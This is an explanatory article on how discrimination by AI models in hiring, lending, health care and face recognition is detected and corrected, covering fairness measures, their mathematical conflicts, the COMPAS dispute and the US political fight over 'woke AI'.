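# Discrimination by AI models: how it is detected and corrected, and the political dispute over correcting it

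## What discrimination by a model means, and why correcting it became a political issue

An AI model discriminates when its output treats people worse because of their race, sex, age or a similar trait, or when it puts a group that shares such a trait at a disadvantage without good reason. Employers use models to screen applicants, and lenders and hospitals use them to estimate risks. Researchers can detect this kind of discrimination and developers can reduce it, but whether developers should do so has become a political question. The European Union and some US states and cities regulate AI to prevent discriminatory outcomes, while the US federal government has treated much of that work as "ideological bias" since 2025.

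The simplest way to demonstrate discrimination by a model is to test whether it scores the same résumé differently under different names. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) describes an experiment in which five AI models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned each résumé's education, experience and skills, and chose names that signal a race and a sex. Because qualifications were random, average differences in score between the groups can be attributed to the names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, scored Black men's résumés an average of 0.30 points lower than white men's, and white women's 0.22 points higher. If an employer advanced everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35 per cent of applicants, a Black man's chance of advancing would be 1.4 percentage points lower than a white man's with similar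 qualifications, and a white woman's would be 1.4 points higher.

The group put at a disadvantage varies with the model and even with the question. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found a gap of 1.92 points in favour of men when GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only a yes or no on otherwise identical candidates. In the same audit, no model from 2024 or later significantly favoured men or white applicants, and most favoured women, Black applicants or both.

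### How a model comes to give a score or an answer

A trained model is a computer program whose output depends on a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand. For each example, the training procedure compares the program's output with the recorded answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the program gives usable outputs for cases outside its examples. Because nobody writes down rules such as "prefer graduates", there is no list of rules that someone could read through to remove the unlawful ones.

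A prediction model takes facts about a person and returns a score. The company pymetrics built many such models for hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of some 4 million job applications from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people who already held the job, labelled as matches, and on random profiles from its database, labelled as non-matches. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. It recommended those who scored above 0.5, and hiring managers were unlikely to look at applications that scored below that. The score therefore measured how closely an applicant resembled current staff. The training data did not cover how well those staff did the job.

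A language model produces text. It is first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, and Becher (2025), in *Is Your Chatbot Really 'Woke'?*, calls the resulting models "probabilistic guessing machines". The writing ranges from literature to online forums, and it can introduce stereotypes, such as those of African Americans from the 1930s, as Humphreys (2025) points out in *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*. An employer can still use a language model to score job applicants, because text can include numbers. If the employer asks for a score from 0 to 100, the model might write "82", but nobody has fitted that number to records of who turned out to be good at the job.

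A model trained only to predict the next word makes a poor assistant, so developers add preference training. People, or another model, compare candidate answers and mark the better one, and training then adjusts the language model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It makes models more useful and polite, and also moves them towards the judgments of whoever marks the answers. Some researchers suspect that this stage explains why newer models often favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that Japanese résumés scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under women's names. It discusses the hypothesis that RLHF overcorrected for older text that favoured men, but its experiment did not test this.

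### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion, age or disability, that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. For example, a US employer may not reject a qualified bookkeeper because she is 58, but it may reject her because she cannot use the accounting software. It may do so even if applicants her age are less likely to know how to use the software, although a court may then ask whether the job requires it.

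The bookkeeper's two rejections correspond to two legal ideas. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, for example when a model marks down a résumé because the name suggests a Black man. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) notes that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship, so a gap between the results for two names shows that the model responds to the name, but not exactly what about the name it responds to.

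Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. The pymetrics games contained no overt demographic information, and the company aimed to remove group differences from each model. Across all positions, its models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators divide a group's selection rate, here the share recommended, by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the gap is too large to be due to chance. The ratio here is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which passes.

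But the US guidelines apply the test job by job. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data failed it for Black applicants. According to *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, a summary of the study by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced at the selection rate of the most favoured group. The study establishes the harm but not whether it was justified, because Bommasani and colleagues did not examine whether the games predict success at work.

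A company that corrects one kind of discrimination can commit the other in doing so. If pymetrics had lowered the pass mark for Black applicants alone, it could have closed the gap in selection rates, but it would have treated applicants differently because of race. Bias correction is any change to a model's data, training, internals or outputs that is meant to reduce a discriminatory pattern. Much of the technical work on it is meant to reduce one kind of discrimination without introducing the other.

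### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is systematic error, the average difference between a model's predictions and the true values. If a lender's model predicts that 90 per cent of a set of borrowers will repay and 80 per cent do, its bias is plus 10 percentage points. Bias in this sense need not involve race. In discrimination law and in most research on fairness, bias means unfair treatment of a group. In the dispute over chatbots, it usually means political slant, a systematic difference in how a model treats positions or people on opposing political sides. Humphreys cites studies in which most language models leaned left of centre on questions such as rent control and abortion, and he notes that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen censor information about the events of Tiananmen Square.

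Any of these can occur without the others. If a firm's managers prefer men, a model that forecasts which applicants they will hire can be accurate and still be unfair to women. A model that overestimates every applicant's salary by $5,000 is wrong but treats the groups alike. Error and unfairness can also occur together. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, a paper on ChatGPT's advice, cites a model for estimating patients' opioid risk from medical records that was less accurate for Black patients. Reducing that model's error for Black patients would also make it fairer. In the hiring example, the two goals conflict because a fairer model would predict the managers' choices less well.

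### "Ethical embedding", and the same verb in the opposite complaint

Ethical embedding, which is not an established term, means deliberately building fairness or other values into a model. A developer can do this by choosing the training data, by telling the people who compare the model's answers which qualities to favor, or by writing a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Researchers have no agreed test for when a value counts as embedded.

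It does have a narrow use in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture (2025)* sets out the definition. Start with a program that has two kinds of reward: $R_0$ for its own task and $R_N + R_E$ for ethical conduct, where $R_N$ covers norms and $R_E$ covers the evaluation of actions. An ethical embedding merges them into one reward, in the simplest case

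$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E),$$

with the weight $w$ just large enough that every best strategy under $R$ is also best by the ethical measure. A delivery robot, say, would lose enough points for shoving pedestrians that shoving never pays, and no more than that. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent (2026)* uses the phrase for the same step, the conversion of several objectives into one. Developers of hiring models and chatbots seldom have anything so tidy. They would first need to write fairness down as a number, and people disagree about which number.

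The same techniques can embed any values in a model. Elon Musk launched the chatbot Grok to counter what he saw as liberal bias in its rivals. According to Humphreys, its system prompt reportedly included an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, which is also a way of embedding values.

President Donald Trump used the same verb to make the opposite complaint in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that state laws are increasingly responsible for "requiring entities to embed ideological bias within models". He gave the example of a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", saying the law might force models to give false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

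The complaint draws on all three meanings of bias. Its argument has three steps: Colorado tells companies to prevent unfair treatment of groups, a company must make its model produce errors to comply, and those errors are ideological because the demand is. The argument depends on the second step, which is much stronger for some corrections than for others. Removing the 0.30-point penalty from a Black man's résumé introduces no error, since the qualifications were the same. Someone could reply that the name itself predicts performance, but that would be an argument for using race. The pymetrics case is harder. If the games do predict who will do well, equal selection rates might mean passing over some better candidates, and Trump's objection would have force.

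### How the dispute reached the White House

When a hiring model rejects an applicant, the applicant rarely learns why, and the public doesn't see the decision. Chatbots made model behaviour more visible, because anyone can question one and post the answer. Becher recounts the episodes that made "woke AI" a political phrase, "woke" being a critics' word for progressive views on race and gender. In one, Google's Gemini produced pictures of white historical figures as people of colour. These pictures especially damaged the case for correcting discrimination, because they were plainly false as history and critics could cite them as proof that a concern for diversity had overridden the facts. In another, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused the AI company Anthropic of trying to "backdoor woke AI", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called inaccurate.

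During the 2010s researchers developed measures of algorithmic bias such as the Word Embedding Association Test. *Bias in AI systems* explains that this test checks how closely a model associates men's and women's names with words for career or family. Companies such as pymetrics began to correct their models, and governments took up the subject. Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in December 2020, New York City began to require bias audits of automated hiring tools in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classed recruitment systems as high-risk. Federal policy reversed in January 2025 with an order, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, that called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and revoked earlier AI policies. In July 2025 Trump told federal agencies, in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, not to buy models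 that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", and the order against state laws followed in December. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Colorado has since replaced its law with one that measures AI systems against existing civil rights law. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, still published a proposed policy statement in July 2026 on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI.

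## How discriminatory patterns get into a trained model

Whether removing a discriminatory pattern makes a model less accurate depends a good deal on how the pattern got there. A developer collects data, picks an outcome to predict and decides which facts about a person the model may use. A language model then goes through preference training, and finally someone acts on the output. Any of these steps can create a gap between groups, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Researchers have tested the choice of outcome directly by changing only the outcome, retraining the model and measuring the effect on the gap. For most of the other steps, they have had only the finished model and have inferred the cause from its errors.

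### Who is missing from the data

Training reduces a model's total error over all its examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose 98 per cent of the photographs in a collection show one group and 2 per cent show another. A program that gets 1 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second wrong has an overall error rate of about 1.6 per cent, which looks acceptable.

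Programs that analyse faces are the standard example. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and compared their errors by sex and skin type. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. These figures are now out of date, and they concern guessing a person's sex, not recognising who the person is.

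The newest figures on face recognition come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that tests programs submitted by developers. These programs score how similar two photographs are, and the user sets a threshold above which the photographs count as showing the same person. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), reports results for one program from 2023 at a single threshold. Two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 matched in about one in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 200 for two different Kenyan women aged 20 or under. For two different Nigerian women over 65, it was about one in 72, some 220 times the rate for the Polish men.

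NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports that some other programs are insensitive to demographics and that some developers have worked on the gaps between groups since 2019. Programs still generally produce more false matches for women, for African and Asian faces, and for the old and very young.

NIST gives two reasons for the gaps: developers did not train on diverse faces, and they did not train their programs to equalise false matches across groups. The first reason fits Grother's observation that some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces. But NIST tests each program as a black box, so it cannot retrain one on different photographs to see whether the gap closes. Missing data is probably not the whole explanation, because women also have more false matches even though photographs of women are common.

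Face recognition can also fail to match two photographs of the same person, and the camera matters more for this error. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and that a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people photographs their faces at an angle. The gaps between groups are much smaller for this error than for false matches.

### Past decisions as labels

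The recorded answers in training data are called labels. When the labels are decisions that people made, training treats every decision as correct, including the unfair ones. If managers rejected qualified women, training penalizes the model for recommending those women. Collecting more of these records does not help, because the model only learns to reproduce the managers' habits more accurately.

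The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and had abandoned by early 2017. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that the team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. The tool gave applicants one to five stars. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often.

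The case is famous, but the evidence is limited. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources and gives no figures for the size of the penalty. Amazon told him that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they looked at its recommendations. Dastin also does not specify what the labels were. If the models learned from who was hired, the managers' choices could explain the pattern, but if they learned only what a typical applicant's résumé looked like, the shortage of women among applicants would be enough to explain it. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random.

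### Predicting the wrong thing

An accurate record can also lead to discrimination if it measures something other than what the user cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The study used the risk scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for a programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

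The program did not use race. Its developer trained it to predict patients' medical costs for the next year, and by that standard it treated the groups alike. At the median score, care over that year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reason, a program that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

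To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models that differed only in their target, and tried them on patients held back from training. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions that flared up during the year. This shows that the choice of target caused much of the gap.

The paper's more famous figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. The researchers took the original program's selections and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. They used the patients' actual illnesses, which would not be available to any model in advance, so the figure is a better measure of the size of the problem than of what retraining can achieve.

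Changing the target made the model less accurate at predicting spending. The patients the cost model flagged accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending, against 12.1 per cent for those the illness model flagged. That loss would matter to a hospital forecasting its bills, but not to one looking for its sickest patients. The case therefore counts against the claim that reducing a disparity means making a model give false results, because the original model accurately predicted spending when the task was to identify illness.

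Developers can check a model's prediction target for bias without waiting for a scandal. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) re-examined the choice between predicting costs and predicting illness, and found that a measure calculated on 1,024 patients' records could identify the less biased target.

### Why deleting the protected trait does not remove the pattern

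The hospital program had no data on race, and Amazon's engineers edited their models to ignore "women's" and similar terms. Neither step could guarantee equal treatment, because other inputs can act as proxies. A proxy is a permitted input, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected trait.

In an invented example, a lender has records of 200 equally creditworthy applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Its loan officers approved 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B in every district. The lender deletes each applicant's group from its records and trains a model to predict approval from district alone.

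| District | Group A | Group B | Approved in the past | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 48 + 6 = 54 | 54% |
| South | 20 | 80 | 12 + 24 = 36 | 36% |

The model is not given applicants' group, but its average score is still 50.4 per cent for group A and 39.6 per cent for group B, a gap of 10.8 points, down from 30. The lender, however, has to turn these scores into yes-or-no decisions. If it approves everyone who scores above 50 per cent, it accepts every applicant from the north and rejects every applicant from the south, so it approves 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. The gap in approval rates is then 60 points, twice the gap the loan officers produced.

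How much of the gap in scores survives depends on how well the inputs reveal the group. Let $d$ be the difference between the two groups' shares living in the north, here $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. In a symmetrical example like this one, the gap in average scores is

$$d^2 \times 30 = 0.36 \times 30 = 10.8 \text{ points}.$$

A real model has many inputs. If together they sorted 95 per cent of people into the right group, $d$ would be 0.9 and 24.3 of the 30 points would remain.

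A model can come to rely on a proxy that nobody chose on purpose. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) cites a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for patients who seldom see a doctor.

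A proxy reproduces whatever gap the labels contain, and the arithmetic would be the same if 60 and 30 per cent were the groups' true base rates, meaning the shares that actually repaid their loans. The district would then help the lender predict a real difference between the groups. The lender could argue that the disparity was justified, and deliberately reducing the district's influence could make its forecasts less accurate. The table can't distinguish this case from prejudice, so the lender would need separate evidence of who repays, including people its officers turned down.

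Language models can detect demographic signals in prose that has no explicit demographic labels, according to research cited by Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. The name is sometimes the main signal. When Hoffstedde and colleagues removed names from their Japanese résumés, the advantage for women almost disappeared. They also cite work in which hobbies and references to languages still introduced bias after names were removed.

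### What language models take from text, and what preference training does to it

A model that predicts the next word reduces its error by matching the frequencies in its training text. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" in 90 of 100 passages, the model does best by giving "she" a probability of about 90 per cent. The frequencies in the text may differ from those in the world, since people write more about some things than others.

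The model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar lists. If a first name often occurs near words about childcare, its numbers will partly reflect that association. When an employer uses the model to score an applicant, the numbers for the name go into the same calculation as the numbers for "ten years' experience", so there is no separate step for the name that an engineer could switch off.

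If a model was trained only on text, its association between a name and an occupation very likely came from that text, because it had no other source. Experiments that change only the name on a résumé do not show which texts created the association. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model on altered text.

Preference training acts on a model's answers, so it can suppress a stereotype in some tasks and leave it in others. Suppose raters mark down every answer that calls men better engineers. The model will give such answers less often, and if the change carries over to other tasks, it will suppress the stereotype there too. But if the raters never compared the scores the model gives to a man's and a woman's résumé, the model can stop expressing the stereotype in conversation and still use it in the scores, where it is harder to notice.

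Hoffmann and colleagues found a pattern that resembles this when they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 pairings of invented freelancers and projects. The model discriminated very little on average, but it gave the same signs of competence different weight depending on the sex and ethnicity that the freelancer's name suggested. An audit that checked only averages could miss this. The experiment does not show whether preference training contributed to the pattern.

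Preference training can also reverse a pattern, and a standard piece of mathematics shows how. Take two candidates with equal qualifications, and let $W$ be the answer that favours the woman and $M$ the one that favours the man. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $W$, then fully optimised training changes the odds from their original value, marked with a 0, to

$$\frac{P(W)}{P(M)} = \frac{P_0(W)}{P_0(M)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

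where $\beta$ is a setting that controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. Say the model at first favours the woman 25 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of raters prefer answers that favour her. With $\beta = 1$, she wins 33 per cent of the time, so the old bias is weaker but still there. With $\beta = 0.2$, she wins 72 per cent of the time. A mild preference among raters has become a strong one in the model. Only a value near 0.37 would give equal treatment, and the formula contains no term that steers training towards it.

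These numbers are invented, and the example shows only that such an overcorrection is possible. It is unknown whether overcorrection explains why recent models often favour women. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested finished models from five developers and found the largest gap in OpenAI's GPT-4o and no significant gap in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. But those models differ in their training text as well as their preference training. A better test would compare copies of one model before and after preference training, or train two copies on the judgments of different raters.

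### What users do with the output

People who use a model can correct its errors, ignore them or make them worse. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors saw the scores alongside other information and influenced who entered the care programme, but their judgment did little to correct for the choice of target. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients from each score level but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. If it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level, the figure would have been 26.9 per cent.

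In a more recent case, British police search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs with a Cognitec program that the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested for the government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the program's false positive rates, the share of searches for someone absent from the database that still return a match. The rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women. The laboratory found such gaps "in a limited set of circumstances", so these rates do not apply to every search.

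Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, and Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias.

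Users also affect the number of false matches, because they decide whose photographs go into a database and whom they search for. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and assumes that two different women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who is not in the database then has about a 20 per cent chance of producing a false match, compared with 0.8 per cent for a man. An operator who searches for 1,000 such women and 1,000 such men should expect about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men, although women are the minority in the database. Doubling the number of women searched for would double their false matches, even with the same program.

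In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that regulators cited poor safeguards and higher false positive rates in stores that mainly served Black and Asian communities. Most known wrongful arrests after a false match have involved people who were not white. The same article, though, describes a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail after police used face recognition to connect her to a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

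## Fairness measures and why they cannot all be satisfied

A fairness measure is a formula that compares a model's decisions or errors between groups. Researchers have proposed many, and a model can pass one and fail another on the same records. When two groups have different base rates, meaning that the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than in the other, only a perfect model can satisfy several of the common measures at once.

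### One lending model and several verdicts

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 500 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 200 would, so the base rates of repayment are 50 and 20 per cent. The lender's model approves 500 applicants in group A and 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 350 | 140 |
| Approved, would default | 150 | 60 |
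| Rejected, would repay | 150 | 60 |
| Rejected, would default | 350 | 740 |

A real lender never learns the values in the two bottom rows, because it can't observe whether applicants it rejected would have repaid. In the formulas below, $G$ is the applicant's group, $Y = 1$ means the applicant would repay, and $D = 1$ means the model approves the loan. For example, $P(D=1 \mid G=A)$ is the share of group A that the model approves.

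Equal selection rates, which researchers also call statistical parity or demographic parity, require

$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B).$$

The model fails because it approves 50 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. The formula doesn't contain $Y$, so a lender can check it without knowing who would repay. For the same reason, a lender could pass by choosing applicants carefully in group A and at random in group B.

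The four-fifths ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher. Here it is 20 / 50, or 0.4, which is half the rule's 0.8 threshold. The rule is for employment, not lending, and comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Researchers have made the ratio a general convention, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026).

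The guidelines treat 0.8 as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. If an employer hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would close the gap. The ratio can also be above 0.8 when rejection rates differ greatly. A lender that approves 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another has a ratio of 0.92, although it rejects people in the second group five times as often.

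Other measures take into account who would repay. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good borrowers that the model approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of would-be defaulters that it approves:

$$TPR = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G), \qquad FPR = P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G).$$

The model approves 350 of the 500 applicants in A who would repay and 140 of the 200 in B, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 70 per cent in both groups. It also approves 150 of the 500 applicants in A who would default and 60 of the 800 in B. The false positive rate (FPR) is therefore 30 per cent in A, four times the 7.5 per cent in B. Equalized odds, a measure that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) credits to Hardt and colleagues, requires each rate to be the same in both groups, so the model fails it.

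Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of approved applicants who repay, $P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G)$. It is 70 per cent in both groups, so the lender faces the same risk of default when it approves an applicant from A as when it approves one from B.

Calibration extends this idea from decisions to scores. If $S$ is the model's score, then for every value $s$

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B).$$

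A model can meet either condition without meeting the other, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. The lender's model has equal precision, yet 30 per cent of the applicants it rejects in A would have repaid, compared with 7.5 per cent in B, so a rejection is a weaker sign of default in A. Conversely, Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a well-calibrated score can have unequal precision at a given cut-off. This happens when, say, most approved applicants in one group are far above the cut-off and most in the other are just over it.

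All of these measures compare groups. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares people, and requires a model to treat similar people similarly. In one common form,

$$|M(x) - M(y)| \le d(x, y),$$

where $M(x)$ is applicant $x$'s chance of approval and $d$ is a number for how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the loan. The lending table can't show whether the model passes, because it contains only totals. The difficulty is in choosing $d$. Two applicants may have equal incomes, but one has parents who could cover a missed payment. Someone has to decide whether that makes them different, and the formula gives no help.

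Counterfactual fairness concerns a single person. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* cites Kusner and colleagues for the wider field of causal fairness to which it belongs. A decision about an applicant from group B is fair in this sense if the model would have made the same decision had she belonged to group A:

$$P(D_{G \leftarrow A}=1 \mid X=x, G=B) = P(D_{G \leftarrow B}=1 \mid X=x, G=B).$$

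$X$ stands for the facts about her, and the arrow means that her group is set to A or B and everything that depends on it changes too. If her group affected where she lives and what she earns, those would also change. This is a much bigger change than swapping the name on a résumé. Nobody can observe what would have happened if she had belonged to the other group, so the lender needs a theory of what causes what, and two analysts with different theories can disagree about whether the same decision was fair.

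### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from counting. In a group of $N$ applicants with base rate $p$, the model approves $TPR \times pN$ people who would repay and $FPR \times (1-p)N$ who would default. Precision fixes the ratio between these two numbers. At 70 per cent, there are three bad loans for every seven good ones, which is $(1-PPV)/PPV$. So

$$\frac{FPR \times (1-p)}{TPR \times p} = \frac{1-PPV}{PPV},$$

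and rearranging gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR.$$

Chouldechova published this identity with $1 - FNR$ in place of $TPR$, where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of good borrowers whom the model rejects. In the lending example, the last two terms are 3/7 and 0.7 for both groups. The first term is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the false positive rates are 30 and 7.5 per cent. If precision and the true positive rate are equal across these groups, the false positive rates must differ by a factor of four.

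If the lender closes the gap in false positive rates, another measure becomes unequal. To raise B's false positive rate to 30 per cent while keeping precision at 70 per cent, it would have to make 240 bad loans and 560 good ones in B, but only 200 people in B would repay. If it instead lowers A's false positive rate to 7.5 per cent at the same precision, the share of A's good borrowers who get a loan falls from 70 per cent to 17.5 per cent. If it gives up equal precision, it can have a true positive rate of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent in both groups, but it then makes 140 good loans and 240 bad ones in B, and precision there falls to 37 per cent.

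The conflict disappears in two cases. If the base rates are equal, the first term is the same for both groups. If the model is perfect, precision is 100 per cent and both false positive rates are zero. Strictly, the second case only requires that the model never approve a defaulter. A lender that approved only the fifth of good borrowers it was most certain about in each group would pass all three tests, while turning away most of the people who deserved a loan.

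In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores, without this loophole. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, in the strong sense that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. People who have the outcome must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't.

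The proof is short enough to run on the lending example. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who would repay, 500 in A and 200 in B. Let $x$ be the average score of would-be defaulters and $y$ the average score of good borrowers. By the other two conditions, these averages are the same in both groups, so

$$500x + 500y = 500, \qquad 800x + 200y = 200.$$

The only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. Every defaulter scores 0 and every good borrower scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If 500 people in each group would repay, both equations would be $500x + 500y = 500$, and many solutions would exist. One is to give everybody a score of 0.5, which meets all three fairness conditions but doesn't help the lender tell who will repay.

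The proof holds however the scores were produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human judges and loan officers, so replacing the model with people would not remove the conflict. Moving the cut-off doesn't help much either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) computed error rates for a calibrated score in two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and the rates differed between the groups at every cut-off.

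Equal selection rates run into the same trouble. A calibrated model's average score equals the group's base rate, so in the example the averages must be 0.5 and 0.2. A group's selection rate is $p \times TPR + (1-p) \times FPR$, and if both error rates match, the difference between the groups' selection rates is

$$(p_A - p_B) \times (TPR - FPR).$$

With rates of 70 and 30 per cent, the gap in approval rates is 12 points. It reaches zero only if the base rates are equal or the model approves defaulters as readily as good borrowers, which makes it no better than choosing at random. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible in this way.

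### The dispute over COMPAS

These theorems grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. It counted scores above 4 as higher risk.

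In the lending example, a false positive is a loan to someone who would default, but in a bail hearing it is a high risk score for a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble. The defendant is harmed by the error.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
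| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

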